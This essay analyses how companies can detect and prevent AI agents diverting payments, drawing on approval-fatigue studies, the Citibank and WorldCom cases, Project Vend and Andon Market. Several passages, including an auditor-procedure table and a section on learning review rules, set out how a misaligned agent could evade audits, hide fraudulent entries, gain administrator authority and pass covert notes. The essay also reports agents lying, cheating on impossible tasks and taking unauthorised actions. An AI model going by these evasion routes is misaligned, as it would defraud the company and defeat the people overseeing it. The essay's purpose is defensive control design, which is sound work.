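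In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report an experiment fairly similar to payables work. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, and planted errors in some of the figures. After the first few tables, participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each.

| Planted error | Share caught |
| --- | --- |
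| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

A fixed rule can find most errors of the first kind in an invoice, so companies need people mainly for errors that take some understanding to spot. Participants caught fewer than a third of those. They were online workers who had a short tutorial, so experienced accountants would presumably do better on invoices.

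Beck and colleagues also required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they flagged an error, and those participants flagged fewer errors. An approval screen has the same problem if approving takes one click and rejecting means filling in a form. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors, so a company that picks its keenest AI users to supervise agents may miss more errors too.

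Giving approvers more time may not help much by itself, and how they use it probably matters more. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent and accuracy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed the task's automatic checks and had to be found by reading or testing the code. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the work met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an approver's confidence is weak evidence that a payment is good. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these faults and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and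 six beginners.

People don't always defer to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task, and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But participants made their own identification before they saw the AI's, whereas a payment approver usually starts with the agent's proposal. A company could copy the experiment's order by having the approver enter the amount and account number from the original invoice before the screen shows the agent's proposal. This would be too slow for 400 payments a day, but reasonable for a few large ones.

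### How often users say yes to agents

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 93%. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Anthropic replaced one routine request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a manager responsible for real money might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison, because it used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with its automated reviewer. Still, a clearly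 dangerous command should be easier to spot than a well-made false invoice.

Users objected much more often when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. This suggests that people engage more with a decision that seems worth making, though they may just have had more preferences about plans.

Interviews and incident reports also suggest that fatigue is part of the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. A payment system should therefore show an approver any earlier refusal for the same invoice or payee.

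*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. A payables manager who sees only "Approve batch 417?" similarly cannot tell what approving it would do.

### Three approvals at Citibank

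In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it sent about $894 million of its own money, including the full outstanding principal, according to a case summary from the legal research service Midpage (2022).

One person entered the payment, another checked it, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. According to the trial court's February 2021 ruling, the loan software would keep the principal inside the bank only if staff filled in three fields. They filled in only one, which all three people believed was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount, and the staff already expected the interest to leave.

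This was an honest mistake by people, but it shows that three approvals can provide no more protection than one. Each reviewer checked the entry against the same wrong idea of how the software worked, so if one missed the error, the others were almost certain to miss it too. A fixed rule that compared the outgoing total with the $7.8 million due would have caught the error, because the total was 115 times that amount.

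Citibank noticed the next day, and some lenders returned about $385 million. Others kept about $500 million, and the trial court ruled in their favor. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports that an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022 because the loan wasn't due until three years after the payment. Citibank settled with the remaining ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Recovering the rest of the money took more than two years, even though Citibank knew who had it.

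Hospitals have also found it hard to make second checks work. Many require two nurses to verify certain medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses carried out the required check for between about half and almost all doses, depending on the hospital, and that there is too little evidence to say whether two nurses make fewer errors than one. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the second check "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday. An approver could easily think the same about a supplier's monthly invoice.

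### Showing the approver the real payment

The approver can release payments in the bank's website or app, which shows the payee, account and amount from the instruction the bank received. The agent can't rewrite that screen if it has no access to the approver's login. The bank doesn't have the purchase order or the warehouse log, so the company's systems still have to supply those directly to the approver. In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) likewise recommend separating an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of it, although they haven't tested their framework.

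Results from Kodathala and colleagues support this design, but only for models acting as approvers. The Citibank case supports it less directly, because the bank's own software produced the uninformative warning. Even a trusted screen has to show the amount that will be paid out.

Each approval should also apply only to the payment shown on the screen. European rules for remote payments require that the payer see the amount and payee, and that the payer's authentication code be tied to both and become invalid if either changes. A signed mandate works similarly, because a changed order no longer matches the hash in the mandate.

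Many tools for building agents don't ensure that the action executed is the one a person approved. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test this in eight approval mechanisms, and four allowed the action to change after approval. Their own design executes only the stored action that the person approved, and it blocked every substitution in automated tests. Like ChainIT's design, it doesn't help if the approver accepts a criminal's account number.

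### Planted errors and reviewer quotas

A company can measure *d* by adding known bad payments to the approval queue and blocking them after the approval step so that they never reach the bank. If an approver catches 40 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence range of about 67% to 89%. The planted payments should include changed bank details, duplicate invoices and purchases that nobody needs, since an approver may be good at catching one kind and bad at catching another. The agent shouldn't know which payments are planted.

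Tests like these reveal weak checking. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff dealt correctly with a median of six of the eight planted errors and hazards but completed only one of the seven steps in the double-check.

It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain some of the rise. The effect of seeing an obvious failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but a company that plants one bad payment a month probably shouldn't expect it to keep reviewers alert.

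Quotas limit how many payments one person may approve in a day. In Anthropic's experiment, detection fell after 50 requests, which supports using quotas but doesn't show the right limit for invoices. With a quota of 50, the company would need eight people to approve 400 payments, and each person would have almost ten minutes per payment. When the approvers reach their quotas, the remaining payments should wait. If the system approved them automatically, an agent could get a bad payment through by submitting it late in the day. Each agent also needs a cap on its requests, because one busy agent could otherwise use up everyone's quota. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test for such a cap in seven agent tools, and none had one.

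### The case for fewer approvals

Eight full-time approvers are expensive, and many companies would do better to ask for fewer approvals. Each unnecessary request takes the approver's attention away from the ones that matter and strengthens the habit of approving automatically.

Anthropic's experiment shows that a tired human reviewer may add little to an automated one. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. This result doesn't justify removing human approval for large payments, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. The automated reviewer also did worse on a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, missing 17%. Anthropic conceded that switching to automated review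 is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

A common design, described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), blocks some actions, allows others automatically, and sends the rest to a person. For payments, a company could block any transfer to an account missing from its supplier records, automatically pay small repeat orders that match their receipts, and have a person review everything else. *Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting payments by risk, using the payee's history, the amount, whether the company could reverse the payment, and anything unusual about the behaviour or device behind it. The sorting has to happen outside the agent's control.

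Zhao and colleagues also advise hospitals to aim double-checks at higher-risk situations. But *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. The checking policy may not be the cause, because units with no second check didn't report significantly more errors than those that checked everything. Units with more errors may have introduced targeted checks in response.

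The earlier formula can show the benefit of selecting which payments to review if *s* becomes the share of *bad* payments that get a review. Suppose fixed rules choose 80 of the day's 400 payments, and those 80 include 60% of the bad ones. The approver also reviews 40 of the other 320 at random, or one in eight, which on average covers another 5% of the bad ones and brings *s* to 65%. As before, the detection rates are assumptions.

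| What one person reviews in a day | Share of bad payments reviewed | Share caught when reviewed | Share passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 400, at 72 seconds each | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| 120 at random, at four minutes each | 30% | 80% | 76% |
| 80 by rule and 40 at random | 65% | 80% | 48% |
| The same, but the agent avoids the rules | 12.5% | 80% | 90% |

Reviewing only selected payments helps considerably with ordinary errors. Reviewing every payment would be better only if the approver could catch more than 52% of bad payments in 72 seconds.

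The last row shows the problem with having humans review only selected payments. A misaligned agent that learns the selection rules can divert small amounts to familiar payees, so that a human sees those payments only in the random reviews. Each diverted payment then has a 10% chance of being caught, and on average nine get through before the first catch. At $4,900 each, those nine total about $44,000, or nearly two months of one agent's allowance.

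## Override from the top and agents with senior authority

A finance chief who wants a payment released can order the approver to release it. Accountants call it management override when a senior person uses their authority to bypass controls that bind everyone else. Second approvals and divided duties are weak against it, because the staff who carry them out usually report to the person giving the order. An AI agent with enough authority could override controls in the same way, and a company might give it that authority without meaning to.

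### Why auditors presume the risk exists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, requires auditors to test for management override even if nothing suggests that the managers are dishonest. The PCAOB reasons that managers can alter accounting records themselves, or direct employees to do it, while the controls otherwise appear to work. Good results from testing the controls therefore don't rule out override.

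Auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 240. According to ciferi, a website for auditors, they may argue that a particular company's revenue carries no special fraud risk, but they can't argue this about override. The IAASB (2025), which sets the standard, has revised it for financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. For most calendar-year companies, the first audit under the new version will be of their 2027 accounts. The latest UK version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, takes effect on the same date.

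Both standards require three procedures. The last column suggests how a misaligned agent might get past each one.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | How an agent might get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing journal entries (the records posted to the ledger) | Picks out suspicious entries, such as round amounts, late entries with little explanation, and entries by people who rarely make them, then examines the support | Posts uneven amounts throughout the month, each with a plausible explanation |
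| Reviewing estimates for bias | Compares last year's estimates with what happened, to see whether they lean one way | Spreads a small bias over many estimates |
| Examining significant unusual transactions | Reads the documents, checks who approved the deal and asks what business purpose it served | Makes many small, ordinary-looking purchases |

The revised international standard also requires auditors to stand back at the end of the audit and reconsider the fraud risk, as ciferi explains.

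Auditors don't always carry out these procedures well. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025), a law firm's summary of common failings found by PCAOB staff, describes audits that tested none of the entries meeting the auditor's own fraud criteria. Some auditors also failed to check that they had a complete list of entries. This failing would matter more if an agent produced the list, since the agent could conceal entries by leaving them out.

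The PCAOB wrote its standard with managers in mind, but the reasoning applies to any agent that can alter the records or instruct those who do. An auditor could sensibly presume that such an agent poses a risk of override, even if it has never misbehaved.

### How WorldCom's false entries got through

WorldCom, a US telecommunications company, made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), the board members who later investigated, found in *Report of Investigation* that the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had directed the fraud.

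WorldCom's largest expense was the cost of carrying calls and data, much of it owed to other companies for the use of their lines. In 1999 and 2000, its finance staff improperly drew down money set aside for expected bills, which reduced the reported cost by about $3.3 billion. When those reserves ran low, Sullivan had staff record $3.5 billion of the costs as assets. This raised reported profit in the short term because a company deducts the cost of an asset over several years rather than all at once. In the second quarter of 2001, $560 million of these entries turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million into a profit of $159 million.

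The entries got through because the people responsible for the lower-level controls did as they were told. Accountants at headquarters routinely posted entries of hundreds of millions of dollars based on a spoken or emailed order. The group that tracked the company's property then adjusted its records by hand to match. When one employee refused to reduce costs without support, the controller, David Myers, threatened to fly to Washington and make the entry himself. Myers also told the employee in charge of the accounting system's security to keep internal auditors out of the area that showed these adjustments, and the employee complied.

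The outside checks failed too. Arthur Andersen, the external auditor, relied heavily on controls that it hadn't tested adequately, and WorldCom repeatedly refused it access to the computerised ledger. The board's audit committee met for as little as three to five hours a year.

WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries in 2002, during a review of capital spending. On May 29, a colleague told them that part of a discrepancy came from "prepaid capacity", a term they had apparently never heard, which amounted to about $800 million a quarter. Gene Morse, one of the auditors, got into the journal entry system and quickly found the first entry because it was so large and round. Sullivan asked for a delay, but Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit, continued and took the matter to a member of the audit committee and to the new external auditor. On June 17, Myers admitted that he had no support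 for the entries and said he wasn't going to create any. WorldCom disclosed the fraud eight days later.

An agent would probably be harder to catch this way. It could break $560 million into thousands of uneven entries and produce convincing documents in seconds if an auditor asked for support. Auditors would need evidence that the agent couldn't have written, such as confirmation from the supplier or the bank.

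WorldCom's executives were inflating profits, not stealing cash, but similar entries could hide diverted funds. If an agent bought computing capacity for its own purposes and recorded it as equipment, the purchase wouldn't appear among the running costs that a budget holder checks each month.

### How an agent could gain senior authority

Administrator rights in the accounting system are the most direct route to override. An agent with those rights could give itself new permissions or lock out the auditors without the compliant employee Myers needed. Companies may grant such rights for harmless reasons, such as letting an agent fix failed software connections overnight.

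Authority to change spending limits can be nearly as powerful. If an agent at the example company raised all 200 monthly limits from $25,000 to $250,000, the agents could pay out $50 million in a month, equal to the company's annual pre-tax profit. A lower cap at the bank would prevent this. The bank offers no similar protection against changes to supplier records, because it will usually pay whichever account the company names.

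An agent that supervises other agents is in something like the position of Sullivan, WorldCom's CFO. His fraud needed the cooperation of several departments, and by late 2001 some employees were balking at the entries. An agent that can write the instructions of the agents below it may meet less resistance. KPMG advises companies to ask who can create, deploy or modify agents, and who approves and monitors that power. No agent that handles payments should have any of these roles.

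Companies are most likely to overlook an executive's own login as a route for override. Suppose a finance chief lets an agent manage her email but gives it no access to the bank or the ledger. The agent can still write "please release this today" to a payables clerk, who sees an order from the boss. At WorldCom, an email like that was enough to move hundreds of millions of dollars in the accounts. If the agent can also use her approval login, the records will show that she approved the payment herself.

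The agent therefore needs an identity separate from hers that marks every message it sends as coming from an agent. The company would also need a rule that no email counts as approval for a payment, whoever sends it.

### Project Vend: one model supervising another

Anthropic has tried putting one model in charge of another in a real but tiny business. In *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its Claude model called Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. In the first phase it worked alone and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a large loss.

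For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Claudius still could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Anthropic also added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on Claudius's financial requests. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise.

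The shop's weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved.

Seymour Cash, the agent acting as the shop's chief executive, was a lenient supervisor. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers generously but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive. Requiring a person to approve purchases didn't prevent these losses, because money also left the shop through refunds and credits. A company that lets an agent grant refunds and credits should count them against the agent's spending limit.

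Anthropic attributes the weak supervision partly to the two agents using the same underlying model and so sharing many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Claudius was also confused about who was in charge. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed without evidence to have the support of a whole department, and Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control. A criminal who persuaded a payments agent that he was its new boss could direct its payments without breaking any of its rules.

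Requiring Claudius to follow procedures, such as researching costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more than giving it a boss. Anthropic also thinks that Clothius succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's. But many things changed at once during the project, and employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

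### Andon Market and its successors

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna also had a corporate credit card. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive in Andon Labs' businesses, and agents below it handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

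By September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, a drop of about $8,000 a month, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Sales were far below even the cost of running the AI. The cause seems to have been poor business rather than diversion of funds, but spending controls would have allowed most of the spending because Luna had the authority to choose the stock.

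Accounts differ on how much authority Luna has. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and takes problems it can't solve to "the Board". The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision. Both could be partly true if the approvals are a formality, but these accounts don't show whether they are.

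Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Such lapses are another reason to enforce spending rules in software outside the agent.

Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company, with access to the company's email, phone and banking. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, but it would combine several routes to senior authority in one system.

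### Which safeguards on executives work on agents

A board can oversee an agent if it gets its information independently of the agent. WorldCom's directors depended on what Sullivan and the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, told them, and a board that relied on an agent's reports could be just as poorly informed. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, records that Luna lied about store actions. Internal auditors should report to the board and have their own access to the ledger and bank statements, with no way for the agent to revoke it.

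Sullivan kept his job for almost four weeks after the auditors first heard of prepaid capacity. He used the time to ask for delays and look for other costs to reclassify. A company could suspend an AI agent on the first day, as long as someone else can still pay the company's suppliers.

Sarbanes-Oxley requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's financial reports. This has no real equivalent for AI agents. An agent can draft the certification, but it has no liberty or reputation to lose if the certification is false. A person has to sign, and the signature provides little assurance if that person can't check what the agent did.

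Criminal liability likewise applies only to the people around the agent. The threat of prosecution didn't stop Sullivan, though it presumably deters many others. Agents may weaken that deterrent. When asked whether Ebbers had pressured him, Sullivan said that Ebbers "could put pressure on you indirectly", and the investigators found no direct evidence of what Ebbers knew about the costs recorded as assets. An executive could set an agent an unrealistic target and never ask how it was met, which might leave prosecutors with even less evidence. Companies can reduce this problem by recording the targets that executives give to agents.

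Whistleblowing is a more promising safeguard, though it failed for years at WorldCom. Many employees suspected the fraud but feared for their jobs, and apparently none took accounting concerns to internal audit before April 2002. Agents have no jobs to lose, so a company could instruct each one to report any order that lacks support. But the company shouldn't assume they will comply, given how readily agents joined the attack in the July 2026 OpenAI incident.

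Human staff may notice more. The baristas in Stockholm put Mona's odd purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". But employees may keep quiet if the agent can dismiss them, and Luna did dismiss one of its staff. Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff, which gives them some protection. A company that puts an agent in charge of people should also not let the agent dismiss them, and should give them a complaints channel that the agent can't read.

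The example company could test this by sending its payables staff and agents an unsupported payment order from the finance chief's account, after arranging for the bank to block the payment. If everyone complied and nobody told internal audit, an agent with access to that account could also get an unsupported payment made without internal audit being told.

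## Finding diversion afterwards: reconciliation and behavioural warning signs

If a bad payment gets past the limits, the divided duties and the approver, the company has to find it in its records. Reconciliation compares two independently kept records of the same money and explains any differences. It works poorly for finding a diversion when the agent wrote both records, or when the second record leaves out the detail that would reveal it.

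### Matching again after payment

Software can also run the three-way match of order, receipt and invoice on bills that the company has already paid. This catches bills that skipped the match before payment, or that passed it because an agent had raised the tolerance.

It also catches duplicate invoices. When the warehouse logs the 40 chairs, the accounting system records $4,800 in a holding account for goods received but not yet billed. The supplier's invoice brings the account back to zero. If an agent then passes a second $4,800 invoice for the same chairs, the account falls to $4,800 below zero and stays there, because no second delivery will offset it. An accountant who reviews old balances in that account will want to investigate the discrepancy.

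### A diversion that the bank statement exposes

The match doesn't show whether the cash moved as recorded in the ledger, so an accountant also compares the ledger with the bank statement. An agent might, for example, send $4,900 to an outside account in March without recording it.

| Line | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Balance on the bank's statement, March 31 | $412,300 |
| Payments in the ledger that haven't reached the bank yet | −$18,000 |
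| Receipts in the ledger that haven't reached the bank yet | +$7,500 |
| Adjusted bank balance | $401,800 |
| Balance in the ledger, March 31 | $406,750 |
| Bank fees that nobody has entered in the ledger yet | −$50 |
| Adjusted ledger balance | $406,700 |
| Unexplained difference | $4,900 |

After the adjustments for timing and fees, the bank balance is still $4,900 lower than the ledger balance. The accountant checks each transfer on the bank statement against the ledger, finds one for $4,900 with no entry, and asks who received it.

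An agent that prepares the reconciliation could hide the difference by listing a made-up $4,900 receipt as still on its way to the bank. People falsify reconciliations too, and ACFE, the fraud examiners' association, found forced or altered ones in 7% of its cases. A reviewer can catch a made-up receipt by checking that every outstanding item reaches the bank the following month. Emett and colleagues describe agents that pull the balances, run the reconciliation, escalate exceptions and compile a package for review, so the preparer may well be an agent. The agent that makes payments shouldn't also prepare the reconciliation, and the reviewer should get the statement directly from the bank.

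### A diversion that reconciles perfectly

Suppose the agent can also create suppliers and book expenses. It adds a cleaning company that doesn't exist, enters a $4,900 invoice from it, pays the invoice and charges the cost to office maintenance. The ledger and the bank statement both show $4,900 going to the same payee on the same day, so the unexplained difference is zero. Companies often buy cleaning without a purchase order, so there may be nothing to match the invoice against. If the company does require an order and a receipt, an agent with enough access can create those too.

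The bank's record is independent of the agent, but it contains only the date, the amount and the payee. To discover that the cleaning supplier is false, someone has to ask the office manager whether anyone cleaned the office.

| Diversion | Bank reconciliation | Statement from the supplier | Asking whoever should have benefited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment missing from the ledger | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
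| Real supplier's payment sent to another account | Misses it | Finds it, because the bill is still unpaid | Misses it, because the chairs arrived |
| Real supplier paid twice for one order | Misses it | Finds it, as a credit | Misses it |
| False supplier, false service | Misses it | Misses it, because the agent can write the statement | Finds it |
| Computing capacity for the agent's own use | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it only if someone checks what the capacity did |

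The supplier's statement is useful only if the company gets it through a contact that the agent didn't supply.

### Delay, and payments that nobody can reverse

Fraud by people already tends to cost more the longer it goes undetected. In ACFE's cases, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months, $100,000 for those that lasted seven to twelve months, and more than $1.1 million for those that lasted over five years. The typical fraud cost its victim $9,400 a month. One of the example company's agents could divert $25,000 a month, more than two and a half times as much, and 200 agents together could divert over 500 times as much.

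The delay also determines whether the company can get the money back. If an accountant reconciles each month's payments five days after the month ends, a diverted payment goes unnoticed for between five and about 35 days, or roughly 20 on average. If the company can dispute a card payment for 60 days, monthly reconciliation would find every unrecorded card payment in time. But a thief who receives a bank transfer may empty the account within a day, and after that even a prompt request to return the money will probably fail. Many instant bank payments are final within seconds. Detecting a diversion made that way mostly just helps prevent another, and an agent that has spent its whole allowance cannot divert more until the limit resets.

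Victims recover little even from human thieves, whom they can usually identify. ACFE found that 56% of organisations recovered nothing and 15% recovered everything.

Payments over a blockchain are often just as final, but the public ledger gives the company an independent record almost immediately, so a program could reconcile them every few minutes. The company loses this advantage in systems like those Zhang and colleagues describe, where agents exchange signed payment updates privately and later settle the total in one blockchain transaction. The company would see a single $3,000 payment where the agent had made 1,000 payments of $3. If the agent keeps the only copy of the updates, the company has no independent record of the individual payments.

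### How fraud by people comes to light

ACFE's 2026 study covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. From July to September 2025, the association asked its certified examiners to describe the largest workplace fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The median loss was $104,000, the average was $1,457,000, and the typical fraud went undetected for 12 months. Because each examiner chose their largest case, an ordinary workplace theft is probably smaller. The association's better-known figure, that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud, is the examiners' estimate and isn't calculated from these cases.

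| First sign of the fraud | Share of cases | If an agent diverts the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tip | 43% | Suppliers and customers can still complain, but colleagues see less |
| Internal audit | 15% | Works if the auditors use records that the agent can't write |
| Management review | 13% | Works if managers read more than the agent's summary |
| Examining documents | 5% | Weaker, because an agent can produce convincing documents in seconds |
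| Account reconciliation | 5% | Works for payments missing from the ledger |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | Works, and can run continuously |
| Confession | 1% | An agent may answer a direct question honestly, but someone has to check the answer |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds. Customers exposed about 9% and suppliers about 5%. Of these three sources, suppliers should remain the most reliable when an agent redirects a payment, because a supplier that hasn't received its $4,800 will ask for it whoever took the money. Employees can still notice missing orders and strange purchases, but they won't overhear an agent talking about the fraud or see it destroying invoices.

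Training the remaining staff to spot fraud may do less to make up the difference than ACFE's calculation implies. ACFE calculates that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so most whistleblowers would have been trained even if training had no effect. Allowing for that, trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely as untrained ones to submit a tip.

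### What a thief's lifestyle gives away

Examiners reported at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of ACFE's cases. The most common was living beyond one's means (39%), followed by financial difficulties (29%), an unusually close association with a supplier or customer (17%), and unwillingness to share duties (12%). An agent has no house, car or debts, so it can't show the two most common signs.

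That may be a smaller loss than it appears from the percentages. Examiners recorded these signs after they knew who was guilty, and the study has no comparison group of honest employees. Suppose that 1% of a company's 1,000 employees are stealing, and that 39% of the thieves and 10% of everyone else seem to live beyond their means. About four thieves and 99 honest people would show the sign, so about 96% of the people showing it would be honest. Such signs are more useful for deciding whose records to check first.

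Some of the less common warning signs do have counterparts in AI agents. An agent that sends a growing share of its spending to one payee could be the equivalent of an employee with an unusually close association with a supplier. An agent that keeps resolving exceptions it should pass to a clerk could be the equivalent of an employee who is unwilling to share duties.

Refusing to take holidays is another traditional warning sign, because a stand-in may notice what the thief has been hiding. Organisations that rotated jobs or required holidays had a median loss of $65,000, against $128,000 for those that didn't, although the organisations with these policies probably had better controls in general. A company can apply the same check to an agent at little cost by pausing it for a week and having someone else do its work. If payments to a supplier stop and nobody complains, the supplier may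 not exist. The stand-in should be a person or another vendor's model, since a second copy of the same model might continue the diversion.

### The fraud triangle and its critics

Auditors look for money troubles partly because of Donald Cressey, an American sociologist who interviewed more than 100 men imprisoned for financial breaches of trust. In *Other People's Money* (1953), he concluded that people in trusted jobs steal when they have a financial problem they feel unable to share, see that they can solve it secretly by abusing their position, and find a way to keep feeling trustworthy, such as telling themselves they are only borrowing. Accountants later adapted these conditions into the fraud triangle of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation.

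Critics object that Cressey studied only convicted people. Without interviewing employees who had the same problems and didn't steal, he couldn't show that the conditions predict theft. Pressure and rationalisation are also mostly invisible until after an investigation, so opportunity is the only condition a company can readily control. In 2004, David Wolfe and Dana Hermanson proposed capability as a fourth element, because many people with a motive and an opening lack the skill or nerve to steal.

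The idea of a secret problem also fits group fraud badly. In ACFE's cases, 49% involved two or more people, who must have shared at least the plan. Defenders can reply that the modern fraud triangle no longer requires secrecy and counts any strong incentive as pressure. That version fits more cases but is harder to test, since almost everyone has some reason to want more money.

### Pressure, opportunity and rationalisation in an agent

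For an agent, the closest equivalent to pressure is a task it can't complete legitimately. METR found that in the July 2026 OpenAI incident, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those that had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. Pressure is also a warning sign of fraud by people. ACFE reports that excessive pressure from within the organisation appeared in only 5% of the fraud examiners' cases, but those cases had the highest median loss of any warning sign, at $532,000.

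Pressure to clear invoices is easier to measure in an agent than in a clerk. A company can count the invoices in each agent's queue that have no valid order, receipt or approval. If an agent clears all of them, someone should check how it did so. The count wouldn't help detect an agent that wants money for its own plans, because such an agent might divert funds even when its queue is empty.

Opportunity carries over most directly, although an agent may find openings that aren't on any list of permissions. The agents in the July incident passed messages through a software installation service, and METR notes that they needed only the minimal permissions for installing software. In a payment system, two agents could similarly leave notes for each other in an invoice's reference field, which no access reviewer would treat as a messaging system.

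Rationalisation may have a counterpart in motivated reasoning, which means arguing towards a conclusion one already favours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses security tests in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An agent that reasons "the supplier will deliver eventually, so I can mark this as received" sounds a lot like Cressey's borrowers.

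People need an excuse to avoid feeling like thieves, but an agent's excuse may have little influence on what it does next. Agents joined the July attack even while recognising that it was outside their tasks. A written excuse is therefore a reason to investigate, but reasoning that contains no excuse doesn't show that the agent did nothing wrong. Agents often write down their reasoning while they work, which gives investigators a practical advantage they lacked with Cressey's prisoners.

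### Testing every payment

Auditors have traditionally tested samples because people can't read everything. If an agent diverts five of its 1,000 payments, an auditor who examines 60 at random has only a 27% chance of seeing even one of the five, while software can test all 1,000.

Complete testing still finds only what the tests look for. A test that compares each payment's account number with the supplier records would pass the false cleaning company every time. Better tests for false suppliers look for patterns that the company's own paperwork doesn't settle:

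- Two suppliers share a bank account or an address.
- A supplier's invoice numbers run 101, 102, 103, as if the company were its only customer.
- One agent created or requested the supplier, and no other agent or employee has ever used it.
- Invoices cluster just below a spending limit.

A misaligned agent that knew about these tests could evade them by skipping invoice numbers or varying the amounts. Forging years of tax filings in a government register would be harder, so checks against outside records are more useful.

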